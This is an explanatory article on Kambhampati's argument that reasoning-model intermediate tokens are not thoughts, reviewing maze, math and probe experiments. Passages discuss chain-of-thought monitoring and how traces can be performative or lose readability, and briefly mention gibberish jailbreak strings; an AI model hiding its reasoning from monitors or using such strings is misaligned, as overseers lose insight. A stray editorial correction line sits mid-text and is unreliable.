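# Subbarao Kambhampati on reasoning models and intermediate tokens, 2025–2026

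## What intermediate tokens are, and why Kambhampati objects to calling them thoughts

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a stretch of text before it answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tokens between the question and the final answer are the intermediate tokens. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the design famous but hid these tokens from users. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed all of them, often pages of text for a small puzzle. Much of this text reads like someone working through a problem aloud, with many a "hmm" and "wait" and an occasional "aha". People commonly call it a chain of thought, and many just call it thinking.

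Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He works on automated planning, the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Since 2025 he has argued that the usual names for intermediate tokens are wrong and harmful.

### How a model learns to produce them

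Reasoning models are meant to address a gap in web data, which is full of finished proofs and articles but has few of the drafts and false starts that led to them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a model trained on such working would learn to reproduce the process behind it. People can write out their working, but this is slow and expensive, and they have limited access to their own thinking. Conventional solvers can produce it cheaply, but only for the problems they solve. The third option is to have a language model write the working, then keep only the attempts that reach a correct answer.

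DeepSeek took the third option, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail. The procedure starts with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and a template with one pair of tags for reasoning and another for the answer. For each question, the model writes sixteen outputs, each a run of intermediate tokens followed by an answer. A program then checks the answers, but not whether the steps before them make sense. It compares mathematical answers with the known ones and runs code against test cases. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for using the tags as instructed.

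The method that turns these rewards into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It scores each output against the others for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and A_i is its "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the other outputs in its group. Suppose that four of the sixteen answers are right and that all sixteen outputs use the tags correctly. Each output with a right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other twelve has about −0.6. The update makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, while limiting the size of each step.

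Training gives the whole output a single score. If a trace contains a blunder but still reaches the right answer, the update makes the blunder more probable along with the rest of the output. The technical basis of Kambhampati's objection is that training selects traces by their final answers.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each. During training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its outputs grew longer.

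R1's training did influence the content of its traces somewhat. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples in a conversational style, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a later stage, a safety model also scored whole responses, including the traces. But neither reward depends on whether a step is correct, and DeepSeek found that the language reward made the model perform slightly worse.

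### The charges

Kambhampati's argument first appeared in April 2025 as *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, a short survey that also ran in the Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences. In May he and nine co-authors rewrote the preprint under its present, more combative title. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it in 2026 to its track for papers that argue for a point of view, so the conference version's title begins with *Position*. Some of the claims changed between versions.

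Kambhampati argues that calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence, and leads research in unproductive directions.

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics". A programmer names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and people then accept the name in place of a demonstration that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the essay only in passing, but their remedy is similar. They propose "derivational trace" as a neutral name for intermediate tokens, whether a person, a solver or a language model produced them. The term is less neutral than G0034, since "derivational" still suggests that the answer derives from the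 trace. The blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* reads McDermott's complaint as one about self-deception among researchers, which is the part most relevant to intermediate tokens.

The charge about evidence rests on experiments, many by Kambhampati's own group, in which models trained on wrong or irrelevant traces still solved mazes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) write on the web page for the conference version that such a result "should be impossible" if traces were "doing the reasoning". That claim is too strong, because the fact that one model can do without meaningful traces in one setting is weak evidence of what another model does with its traces.

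Kambhampati and colleagues worry about giving users false confidence. People often ask these models for answers they don't already have and can't check. A wrong answer is more persuasive after several pages of what looks like careful working than it is alone, so Kambhampati and colleagues consider it dangerous to deliberately make the working look more human. They include R1's extra training for readability in this criticism.

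The last objection concerns what researchers spend their time on. Some treat the length of a trace as a measure of effort, so some papers take longer traces as a sign that a model is learning to reason, while others take shorter ones as a sign that it is learning to reason efficiently. SearchFormer's developers trained it on step-by-step records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and called it "more optimal" than A* because its traces were shorter. But if the model isn't searching when it writes a trace, the trace's length doesn't measure search effort, and the comparison with A* is meaningless.

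Work on readable traces is fruitless, and a user's confidence is false, only if the traces don't mean what they appear to mean. Both charges therefore depend almost entirely on the evidence for that claim.

The 2026 version also makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. The claim covers only raw tokens, not the tidied summaries that some companies show to users. It also excludes tool calls, the instructions a model sends to outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Those must make sense to the program that receives them, and their effects may be irreversible. The authors dispute the belief that intermediate tokens show end users how the model works, and leave aside research on how the tokens help the model itself.

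Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens "don't necessarily have to" carry meaning a person can interpret, not that they never do. They suspect that any such meaning is a by-product of human explanations in the training data. They would therefore have a third party verify the model's answers and decisions, rather than rely on traces for safety monitoring as other researchers propose.

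### The "aha moment"

Both sides of the dispute have used the same example, an output DeepSeek found while training R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later, it produced the words "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and started again.

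*DeepSeek-R1* presents the passage as a model learning to rethink, and as an aha moment for the researchers as well. The paper also uses "aha moment" for a sudden rise during training in how often the model wrote "wait" while reflecting. DeepSeek takes this rise as a clear sign that the model was developing new ways of reasoning without anyone teaching them.

The printed passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The fourth-degree equation is correct. After the "aha", the model squares both sides, as it did the first time, and the excerpt ends when it is about to square them again. The lines that DeepSeek cut may contain an error, but the remaining lines show the model starting over with the same method.

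When a person says "aha", the word marks a sudden change in their internal state. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such state. It produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run of the network over the text so far, and the pass after "aha" differs from the previous one only in that the text is one token longer.

This is close to right as a description of the mechanism. During a forward pass, the network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers at each token and layer, and uses them when processing later tokens. But the text determines the activations. If you discard them and give the same model the same text, it computes the same ones again, so they are not a separate record in which the model could have stored a realization.

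Something inside the model may still change when it outputs "aha". A list of chess moves determines the position on the board, including a forced mate that nobody has noticed yet. Similarly, activations can hold a result that no word in the text expresses, and the model computed the probability of "aha" from its activations. The argument from architecture therefore can't settle whether the word coincides with an internal shift, which has to be measured.

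The early measurements were weak. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared small "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with ordinary chat models on logic and number puzzles. They reported that the distilled models' activations separate easy puzzles from hard ones in the early layers but less clearly in the later ones, and they concluded that the "aha moment" alters how a model perceives difficulty. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when the groups overlap. Their scores lie between −0.045 and 0.010, which means there was almost no separation at any depth. The comparison was also between kinds of model, so it does not show what happens when an "aha" appears.

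Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, were right to look at a model's internal activations. In a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, they searched 32,768 patterns of activation for those that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait" as the next token. Then they strengthened or weakened single patterns and let the model continue writing. One pattern made it return to the beginning of the problem, another filled the text with expressions of uncertainty, and a third made it wrap up or carry on, depending on whether the pattern was strengthened or weakened. The change in the later text is the interesting result, since the researchers had chosen the patterns for their effect on "wait" itself. However, the sample continuations all come from one prompt, about three primes that add up to 100, and some large adjustments produced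 only "WaitWait" repeated.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a better test on the full-size R1 in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations which of four options it will finally choose. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start of the trace, well before another language model could identify it from the text. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted one option with over 90% confidence before R1 wrote a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

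This result doesn't fully support either side. It shows internal content that the words don't express, which Kambhampati's reply leaves no room for. But it also shows text that goes on deliberating after the matter is settled, as he would expect. The researchers call such text "performative", a term they take from a paper by his group.

Boppana and colleagues counted realizations ("aha" moments), reconsiderations and backtracking in R1's traces. They write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's belief, but their counts show a smaller difference. Such steps made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the rest. For realizations alone, the figures were 0.4% and 0.9%. These steps were therefore about twice as common where the model was less sure, and some of that difference may come from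 harder questions, which would produce both doubt and second attempts. The timing is also weak evidence that these steps reflect changes in belief. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading on recall questions but not on harder science questions, and in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS the order was reversed. The results also varied considerably with the size of the window the researchers chose.

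The evidence favors some link between words like "aha" and the model's uncertainty, but no one has yet tied a particular "aha" to a particular change inside the model.

[Correction: the paragraph above should start at "The evidence favors"; the words before that break the no-first-person rule and should be cut.]

Another difficulty for DeepSeek's reading is that shifts of strategy rarely seem to help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label more than a million traces for such shifts. About 6.3% had one. In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% of those without. Models presumably shift more often on problems they find hard, but when the researchers compared traces on the same problem, those with a shift were still right less often, by about eight percentage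 points. For R1 itself, they report conflicting shift rates, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, so their case against DeepSeek's own model is weak.

Words like "Wait, we need to reconsider" did little good when the smallest model produced them unprompted. But when the researchers queried the model a second time and appended a sentence beginning with those words, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

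### Prompt augmentation

If intermediate tokens aren't thoughts, something still has to explain why answers improve when a model writes them. Kambhampati's suggestion is that they work as a prompt augmentation, extra text that makes a correct completion more likely. The April 2025 version puts it as a formula. For a task T, there is some PA such that

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

T is the task prompt, PA is the added text, and T + PA is the two together. LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x. Sol(y, T) holds if a verifier decides that y contains a solution to T, and P is the probability that Sol(y, T) holds. In words, there is some added text that makes the model more likely to solve the task.

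In the formula, PA doesn't have to be readable by a person. "Let's think step by step" is one example of PA. Another is the strings of apparent gibberish used in attacks on language models, which are added to a request to get a model to give answers it would otherwise refuse. On this account, a reasoning model has learned to write its own additions. Ideally, a function would take any task and return an addition that works for it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a second model could propose the additions, in any vocabulary, with reinforcement learning keeping whatever raises accuracy. That was their first guess at how o1 worked. In the 2026 version, they add that the tokens may bring an unfamiliar problem closer to those the model was trained on.

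The authors call this account speculative, and it is also very permissive. Writing the correct answer into the prompt would satisfy the inequality, and so would a flawless proof. The formula holds whether a model's traces are sound reasoning or noise that happens to work. The experiment with "Wait" can't distinguish these cases, since every cue the researchers tried was a meaningful English sentence. Telling them apart requires removing the meaning from a trace while keeping its form, then checking whether the answers get worse.

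## Experiments on whether correct answers need valid traces

Nobody can run this test cleanly on R1, because no program can decide whether pages of ordinary English are sound reasoning. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025; published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, including Kambhampati, chose a problem where a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30×30 grid. The main models had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes each. For every maze, the training data gave a trace and then a correct path.

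The traces record the steps of A* search, in a format that Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) devised at Meta for Searchformer. In *Beyond A\**, they report that models trained on such traces found the best path more often than larger models trained only on solutions, even with a tenth of the training data. They attributed this to the search steps in the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues asked whether the traces help because of what they mean.

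### Checking a trace step by step

A* explores a maze outward from the start, trying the most promising cells first. For each cell n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. In these mazes, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. At each turn it closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can read the path back.

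Suppose the start is (1,3), the goal is (2,5) and there is a wall at (2,3). At the start, g is 0 and h is 1 + 2 = 3. The trace begins:

```
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 0 3 c1 c4
create 1 2 c1 c4
create 1 4 c1 c2
```

"Create" puts a cell on the open list, "close" moves it to the closed list, and the numbers after each "c" are g and h. A valid next line is `close 1 4 c1 c2`, since (1,4) is on the open list with f = 3 and the other two cells have f = 5. If the model wrote `close 2 4 c2 c1` instead, the checker would reject the trace because no line has created (2,4) yet, even though that cell is free and lies on a shortest path.

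The checker replays the whole trace in this way. To pass, a trace must break no rule, close the goal, and yield the path that the model then gives as its plan. One bad line among hundreds is enough to fail. However, the checker's list of errors doesn't include closing cells in the wrong order, so a model could apparently close (0,3) before (1,4) and still pass.

### Correct plans with faulty traces

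Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have corridors and no loops, and another on Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls. Both models were trained only on correct traces. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the Wilson model solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. The researchers conclude that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct plan, since otherwise every correct plan would have followed a valid trace.

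That is a very demanding standard, and their own error counts are evidence against their conclusion. Across all five kinds of test maze, the Searchformer-style model's plan was right about 97% of the time after a valid trace and about 10% of the time after a faulty one. Much of the 97% follows from the definition, because a trace counts as valid only if the plan matches it. Some of the faulty traces also hit the model's 32,000-token limit before reaching a plan. Still, checking this model's trace is a good way to judge whether it solved a maze.

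Correct answers are less likely to have valid traces on harder problems. In another test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes for which A* produces between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct plans had valid traces. On mazes requiring 4,000 to 4,500 A* tokens, the share was 51.8%. That figure is rough because the model solved only 81 of those 500 mazes, but the share fell steadily across the test sets.

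Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), again with Kambhampati, found the same pattern in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used computer-generated school math problems, for which a program can determine the quantities each step should use. They trained a model on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations. The share of its correct answers that had invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23.

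Many of these invalid traces were almost valid. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 234 had a step that used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. In another 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero, so the error didn't affect the answer. The checker couldn't parse nearly half of the 750 because they were so malformed. An invalid trace may therefore contain most of the working that leads to the answer, so these percentages don't measure how often a model reaches an answer without using its trace.

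### Swapped traces

In the more surprising experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training examples, so that each maze came with a correct A* trace for a different maze, followed by the correct path for its own. Models trained this way write no valid traces. Their traces start in the wrong place and run through walls. Yet their plans are often better than those of models trained on correct traces.

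The table gives the percentage of mazes solved after each kind of training. For models trained on correct traces, the "valid" column gives the share of correct plans that had valid traces. DFS mazes have long corridors and no loops, while Drunkard mazes are caves that a random walk carves out.

| Trained on | Tested on | Solutions only | Correct traces | Valid | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
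| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 97.7 | 83.3 |
| Wilson | DFS | 0.0 | 54.0 | 92.0 | 52.6 |
| Wilson | Drunkard | 0.1 | 0.0 | – | 11.7 |
| Searchformer-style | Searchformer-style | – | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 |
| Searchformer-style | Wilson | – | 40.8 | 89.0 | 45.8 |
| Searchformer-style | Drunkard | – | 62.1 | 85.2 | 95.4 |

On Wilson mazes, swapped traces, which belong to a different problem, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%. The model can therefore benefit from writing a trace here even when the trace isn't about the maze it is solving. Swapped traces kept their advantage when the researchers retrained the Searchformer-style models from different random starting weights.

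A model can still learn from swapped traces how grids work in general, because each trace lists neighboring cells with costs that rise by one per step. Swapping removes only the information about the particular maze.

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of traces they swapped, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy first fell as the share rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. The model solved 64.7% of new Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. The researchers infer that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, and mixing swapped and unswapped traces makes both harder. If so, the model trained only on swapped traces has learned to find the path without using the trace's content.

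The result looks different in a model already trained on large amounts of text. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written out in English. Training on swapped traces raised its accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. The researchers take this gain as a sign that their findings can extend to pretrained models, but training on solutions alone raised accuracy to 99.7%. On DFS mazes, accuracy was 76.6% with swapped traces, 78.2% with solutions alone and 99.3% with correct traces.

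The authors suggest that Qwen may have seen mazes in its original training and only needed to learn the answer format. This would explain why it did well when trained on solutions alone, but not why correct traces beat swapped ones by almost 23 points on DFS mazes. On Drunkard mazes, training on solutions alone scored 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped traces. Swapped traces gave no clear benefit on any kind of maze in this experiment.

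In school math, training on swapped traces did no better than using no traces. Puduppully and colleagues' model solved 81.7% of problems within the training range after training on swapped traces, while a model that wrote no trace solved 87.6%. Most of these problems were short, and both models' accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. On problems with 15 operations, the model with swapped traces was right 19.9% of the time, the one without traces 24.7%, and the one with correct traces 98.8%. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

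Puduppully and colleagues suggest why the results differ from those on mazes. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout but the same grid size, while a longer math problem needs more calculations in sequence, possibly more than a model can do in one forward pass. If so, the trace has to contain real intermediate results, though not all of them have to be readable. When the researchers scrambled roughly the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, accuracy at 15 operations was 98.5%. None of the resulting traces passed the checker, although most of each one was intact. With about 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy fell to 74.9%.

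### After reinforcement learning

R1 learned from rewards for correct answers, so Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their maze models further with GRPO, on 10,000 new mazes. The share of mazes solved by the Searchformer-style model that had learned from correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct plans with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39% of all mazes, so the whole improvement came from plans with faulty traces.

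This is good evidence for Kambhampati's point that rewarding correct answers doesn't keep traces valid. But the Wilson model improved from 79.9% to 89.6% while its trace validity stayed near 98%, so whether traces become less valid when only the answer is rewarded depends on the model and the problem. The models trained on swapped traces also improved, to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on Searchformer-style ones, without ever producing a valid trace.

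Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) at the University of Michigan found that GRPO can also make up for bad traces in ordinary math problems. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, they planted realistic mistakes in the worked solutions used to train a 1-billion-parameter model. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Many of those examples also ended in a wrong answer, so the drop can't be attributed to bad traces alone. After GRPO, accuracy was about 60% however bad the examples had been.

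Eight examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, prepared the model for GRPO even better, and it reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from the examples and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy figures support the claim about form, but can't show whether the final traces are sound.

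### Trace length and difficulty

Mazes also allow a test of Kambhampati's objection to treating a trace's length as a measure of effort, because the number of steps A* takes measures a maze's difficulty. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's traces were almost always longer for harder problems, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). On Searchformer-style mazes, the correlation was 0.02.

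In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) gave the Wilson model 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, which are trivial for A*. In the example they print, A* closes eight cells and finds a path of four moves. The model solved 5 of the 100, and on some of the easiest it kept generating tokens until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, and little on how hard the problem is.

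The open-grid results are a good reason not to read a long trace as a sign of a hard problem. The 0.02 is less informative than it looks, because the Wilson model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes. Trace length might still track difficulty on tasks a model can do. The 0.98 doesn't show that it does, because a model that copies A*'s traces well will copy their length too.

### Questions in ordinary language

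Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) extended the experiment to questions in English in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in 2026. In one of their datasets, a model reads a list of facts about someone's career and must find which other employer the person worked for during a certain job. The trace gives the relation between the periods of the two jobs, then quotes the fact that answers the question. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on correct traces, on traces with the wrong relation and the wrong fact, or on answers alone. The training answers were always correct.

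Correct traces don't guarantee better answers, and the results varied by task and model. On the career questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% with wrong traces, 60.3% with answers alone and 52.9% with correct traces. On real search queries, correct traces did best, at 26.3% against 20.3% for wrong ones. On simple reading puzzles, answers alone did best. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, did better on the career questions with correct traces (82.0%) than with wrong ones (79.3%).

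Bhambri and colleagues argue that whether a trace is correct is not reliably related to whether its answer is correct. They report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. If that is the share of all problems where both were correct, it would be low whenever correct traces or correct answers were rare, even if the two were linked. Their statistical test of independence covers only models trained on wrong traces, where a link would be least likely. There is also some doubt that these models produced wrong traces, since on the career questions, models trained to quote wrong facts still quoted the right one 57% and 74% of the time.

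They also split 100 people into four groups, each of which saw one kind of trace, and asked them to rate the traces on a five-point scale. R1's traces scored 3.31 for how well they explained the model's conclusion, while the short correct ones scored 4.86. People also found R1's traces far more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the short correct ones. An earlier paper on the same ratings, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), reports that the differences between these two kinds of trace were statistically significant on every measure. Yet training on R1's traces gave the best accuracy in three of four models.

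The traces that are best for training a model aren't necessarily the easiest to read. The ratings don't show whether R1's traces are valid, because a long trace is tiring to follow even when every step is right.

The best independent evidence comes from *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), in which Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley tested which features of a trace matter when one model learns from another. They damaged 4,618 traces from the reasoning model QwQ in various ways, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

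| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 |
| Intact traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its steps has little effect. The claim about structure is convincing, because shuffling the steps eliminated the whole benefit of training. But the claim about content is too strong. Training on intact traces added 9.6 points and training on traces with 70% random digits added 5.3, so the random digits removed nearly half of the gain. Small differences between the reported scores also mean little, since one of the four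 test sets has only 30 problems.

Li and colleagues' closest match to the swapped maze traces was replacing steps with ones from other problems, which left the model 12 points worse than no training. The comparison isn't exact, because they mixed steps from many problems within one trace, whereas each swapped maze trace was a coherent record of a single search. A model could learn to ignore a coherent trace for the wrong maze, but Li's model learned to produce disjointed traces that referred to nonexistent earlier steps or had a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

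## The case for reading traces as reasoning, and where the two sides part

Some researchers who read traces as reasoning think that models work much as people do. Others think only that a trace is connected enough to what the model is doing to be worth reading.

### The opposing views

Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI's technical staff, takes the strongest position. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. For Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the journalist John Pavlus asked Bubeck whether the model had used anything besides its chain of thought, such as the proof checker Lean. Bubeck answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

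Bubeck added that anyone could look at the chain of thought because OpenAI had released it, but the release was a summary that two human experts had produced with another OpenAI model. Readers can infer little from the orderly summary about how orderly the raw text was.

Bubeck also dismisses older negative results. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses under fairly simple conditions. He calls this wrong and blames a quirk of training that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. He may be right about Apple's finding, but his reply doesn't address Kambhampati's maze experiments, since a model that never gave a wrong answer could still write invalid traces.

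Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, argue that four habits help models improve through reinforcement learning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen's text had shown more of all four habits than Llama's.

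Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits made the difference by first training Llama on worked examples that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Examples filled with placeholder tokens of the same length left Llama at 30–35%. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones.

Both sides can use these results. The failure of the placeholders counts against the idea that any extra tokens help, although researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots can sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. The success of the wrong solutions fits Kambhampati's view that correctness matters little. In *Position*, he and his colleagues group Gandhi's work with DeepSeek's "aha moment" as attempts to read human behavior into familiar phrases. That is a fair doubt about the labels, which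 another language model assigned. But Gandhi and colleagues also changed the training examples, and the model's performance changed with them. They did not test examples with the same checks and backtracks applied to the wrong puzzle. If Llama had learned as much from those, the form of the habits alone would have been enough to produce the improvement.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, makes the more modest claim that traces are an imperfect but useful sign of what a model is doing. Today's models reason in ordinary language, so their traces may reveal an intent to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds an argument from Emmons and colleagues that on sufficiently hard tasks a model can't reach the answer without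 writing out steps, so those steps must contain real information.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because new rewards or architectures could end it. Such an architecture may be coming. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets the model work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

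Kambhampati agrees with Korbak and colleagues that traces may not stay readable. *Position* predicts that any meaning they have may fade as developers train further on outcomes alone. Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep traces readable, while Kambhampati would let models use whatever raises accuracy, including vectors that correspond to no word. If he is right that readers learn little from traces, keeping them readable would lower accuracy for no benefit, but otherwise developers who followed his approach would give up evidence that they could not easily get back.

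### Needing meaning and using it

The maze models that learned from swapped traces show that a model can do without meaningful traces, but a model that has meaningful traces may still use them. Similarly, someone who can add a column of figures mentally may still rely on the carried digits when they are written down. To find out whether a model relies on its trace, you have to change the trace and see what happens to the answer.

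Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this sentence by sentence. They took 20 traces from a distilled version of R1 with 14 billion parameters, one right and one wrong for each of ten math problems. For every sentence S, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with S in place. They also had it continue 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote some other sentence T instead, and kept the cases where T differed in meaning from S. The importance of S is then

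importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S kept, and p(A′ | T differs from S) is the distribution with S replaced. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, giving 20, but the leading 6 (0110 in binary) needs only three. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily until the thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The model got 419,430, found that it takes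 19 bits, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and finally explained the conflict by the leading zero.

This is good evidence that the model used the meaning of the thirteenth sentence, since it went on to do what the sentence proposed. It doesn't establish how common such sentences are. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and they chose problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, where a single choice is most likely to matter.

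In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Berkeley found many steps that hardly matter. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two changes. For example, if altering a step moves the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.79 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 with them altered, the score is (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105.

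Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of math problems, the share of such steps ranged from nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B to nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely hurt accuracy in the Nemotron model, while deleting the highest-scoring ones quickly ruined it. Some decorative steps were correct self-checks. When the researchers corrupted the steps before such a check, the model sometimes followed the corrupted steps despite the check.

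The two studies are compatible, since a trace can contain a few decisive sentences and a lot of padding. The 30–60% figure may also be too high. Bogdan and colleagues found that forcing an immediate answer completely misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, which mattered because of the calculation it started. Zhao and colleagues force an immediate answer every time, so their scores for planning steps are probably too low. Even if the figure is right, 40–70% of steps have some measurable effect.

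Kambhampati disputes little of this research, and *Position* cites *Thought Anchors* among the work it exempts from its criticism. But he denies that a user can rely on a trace, and Zhao and colleagues give him some support, because decorative steps appear alongside effective ones and look the same. He also asks whether a trace leads to the solution "in some logical way", beyond changing the probabilities of the next token. This contrast fails because everything a language model reads affects it by changing those probabilities. The relevant question is whether the change follows from what the text means.

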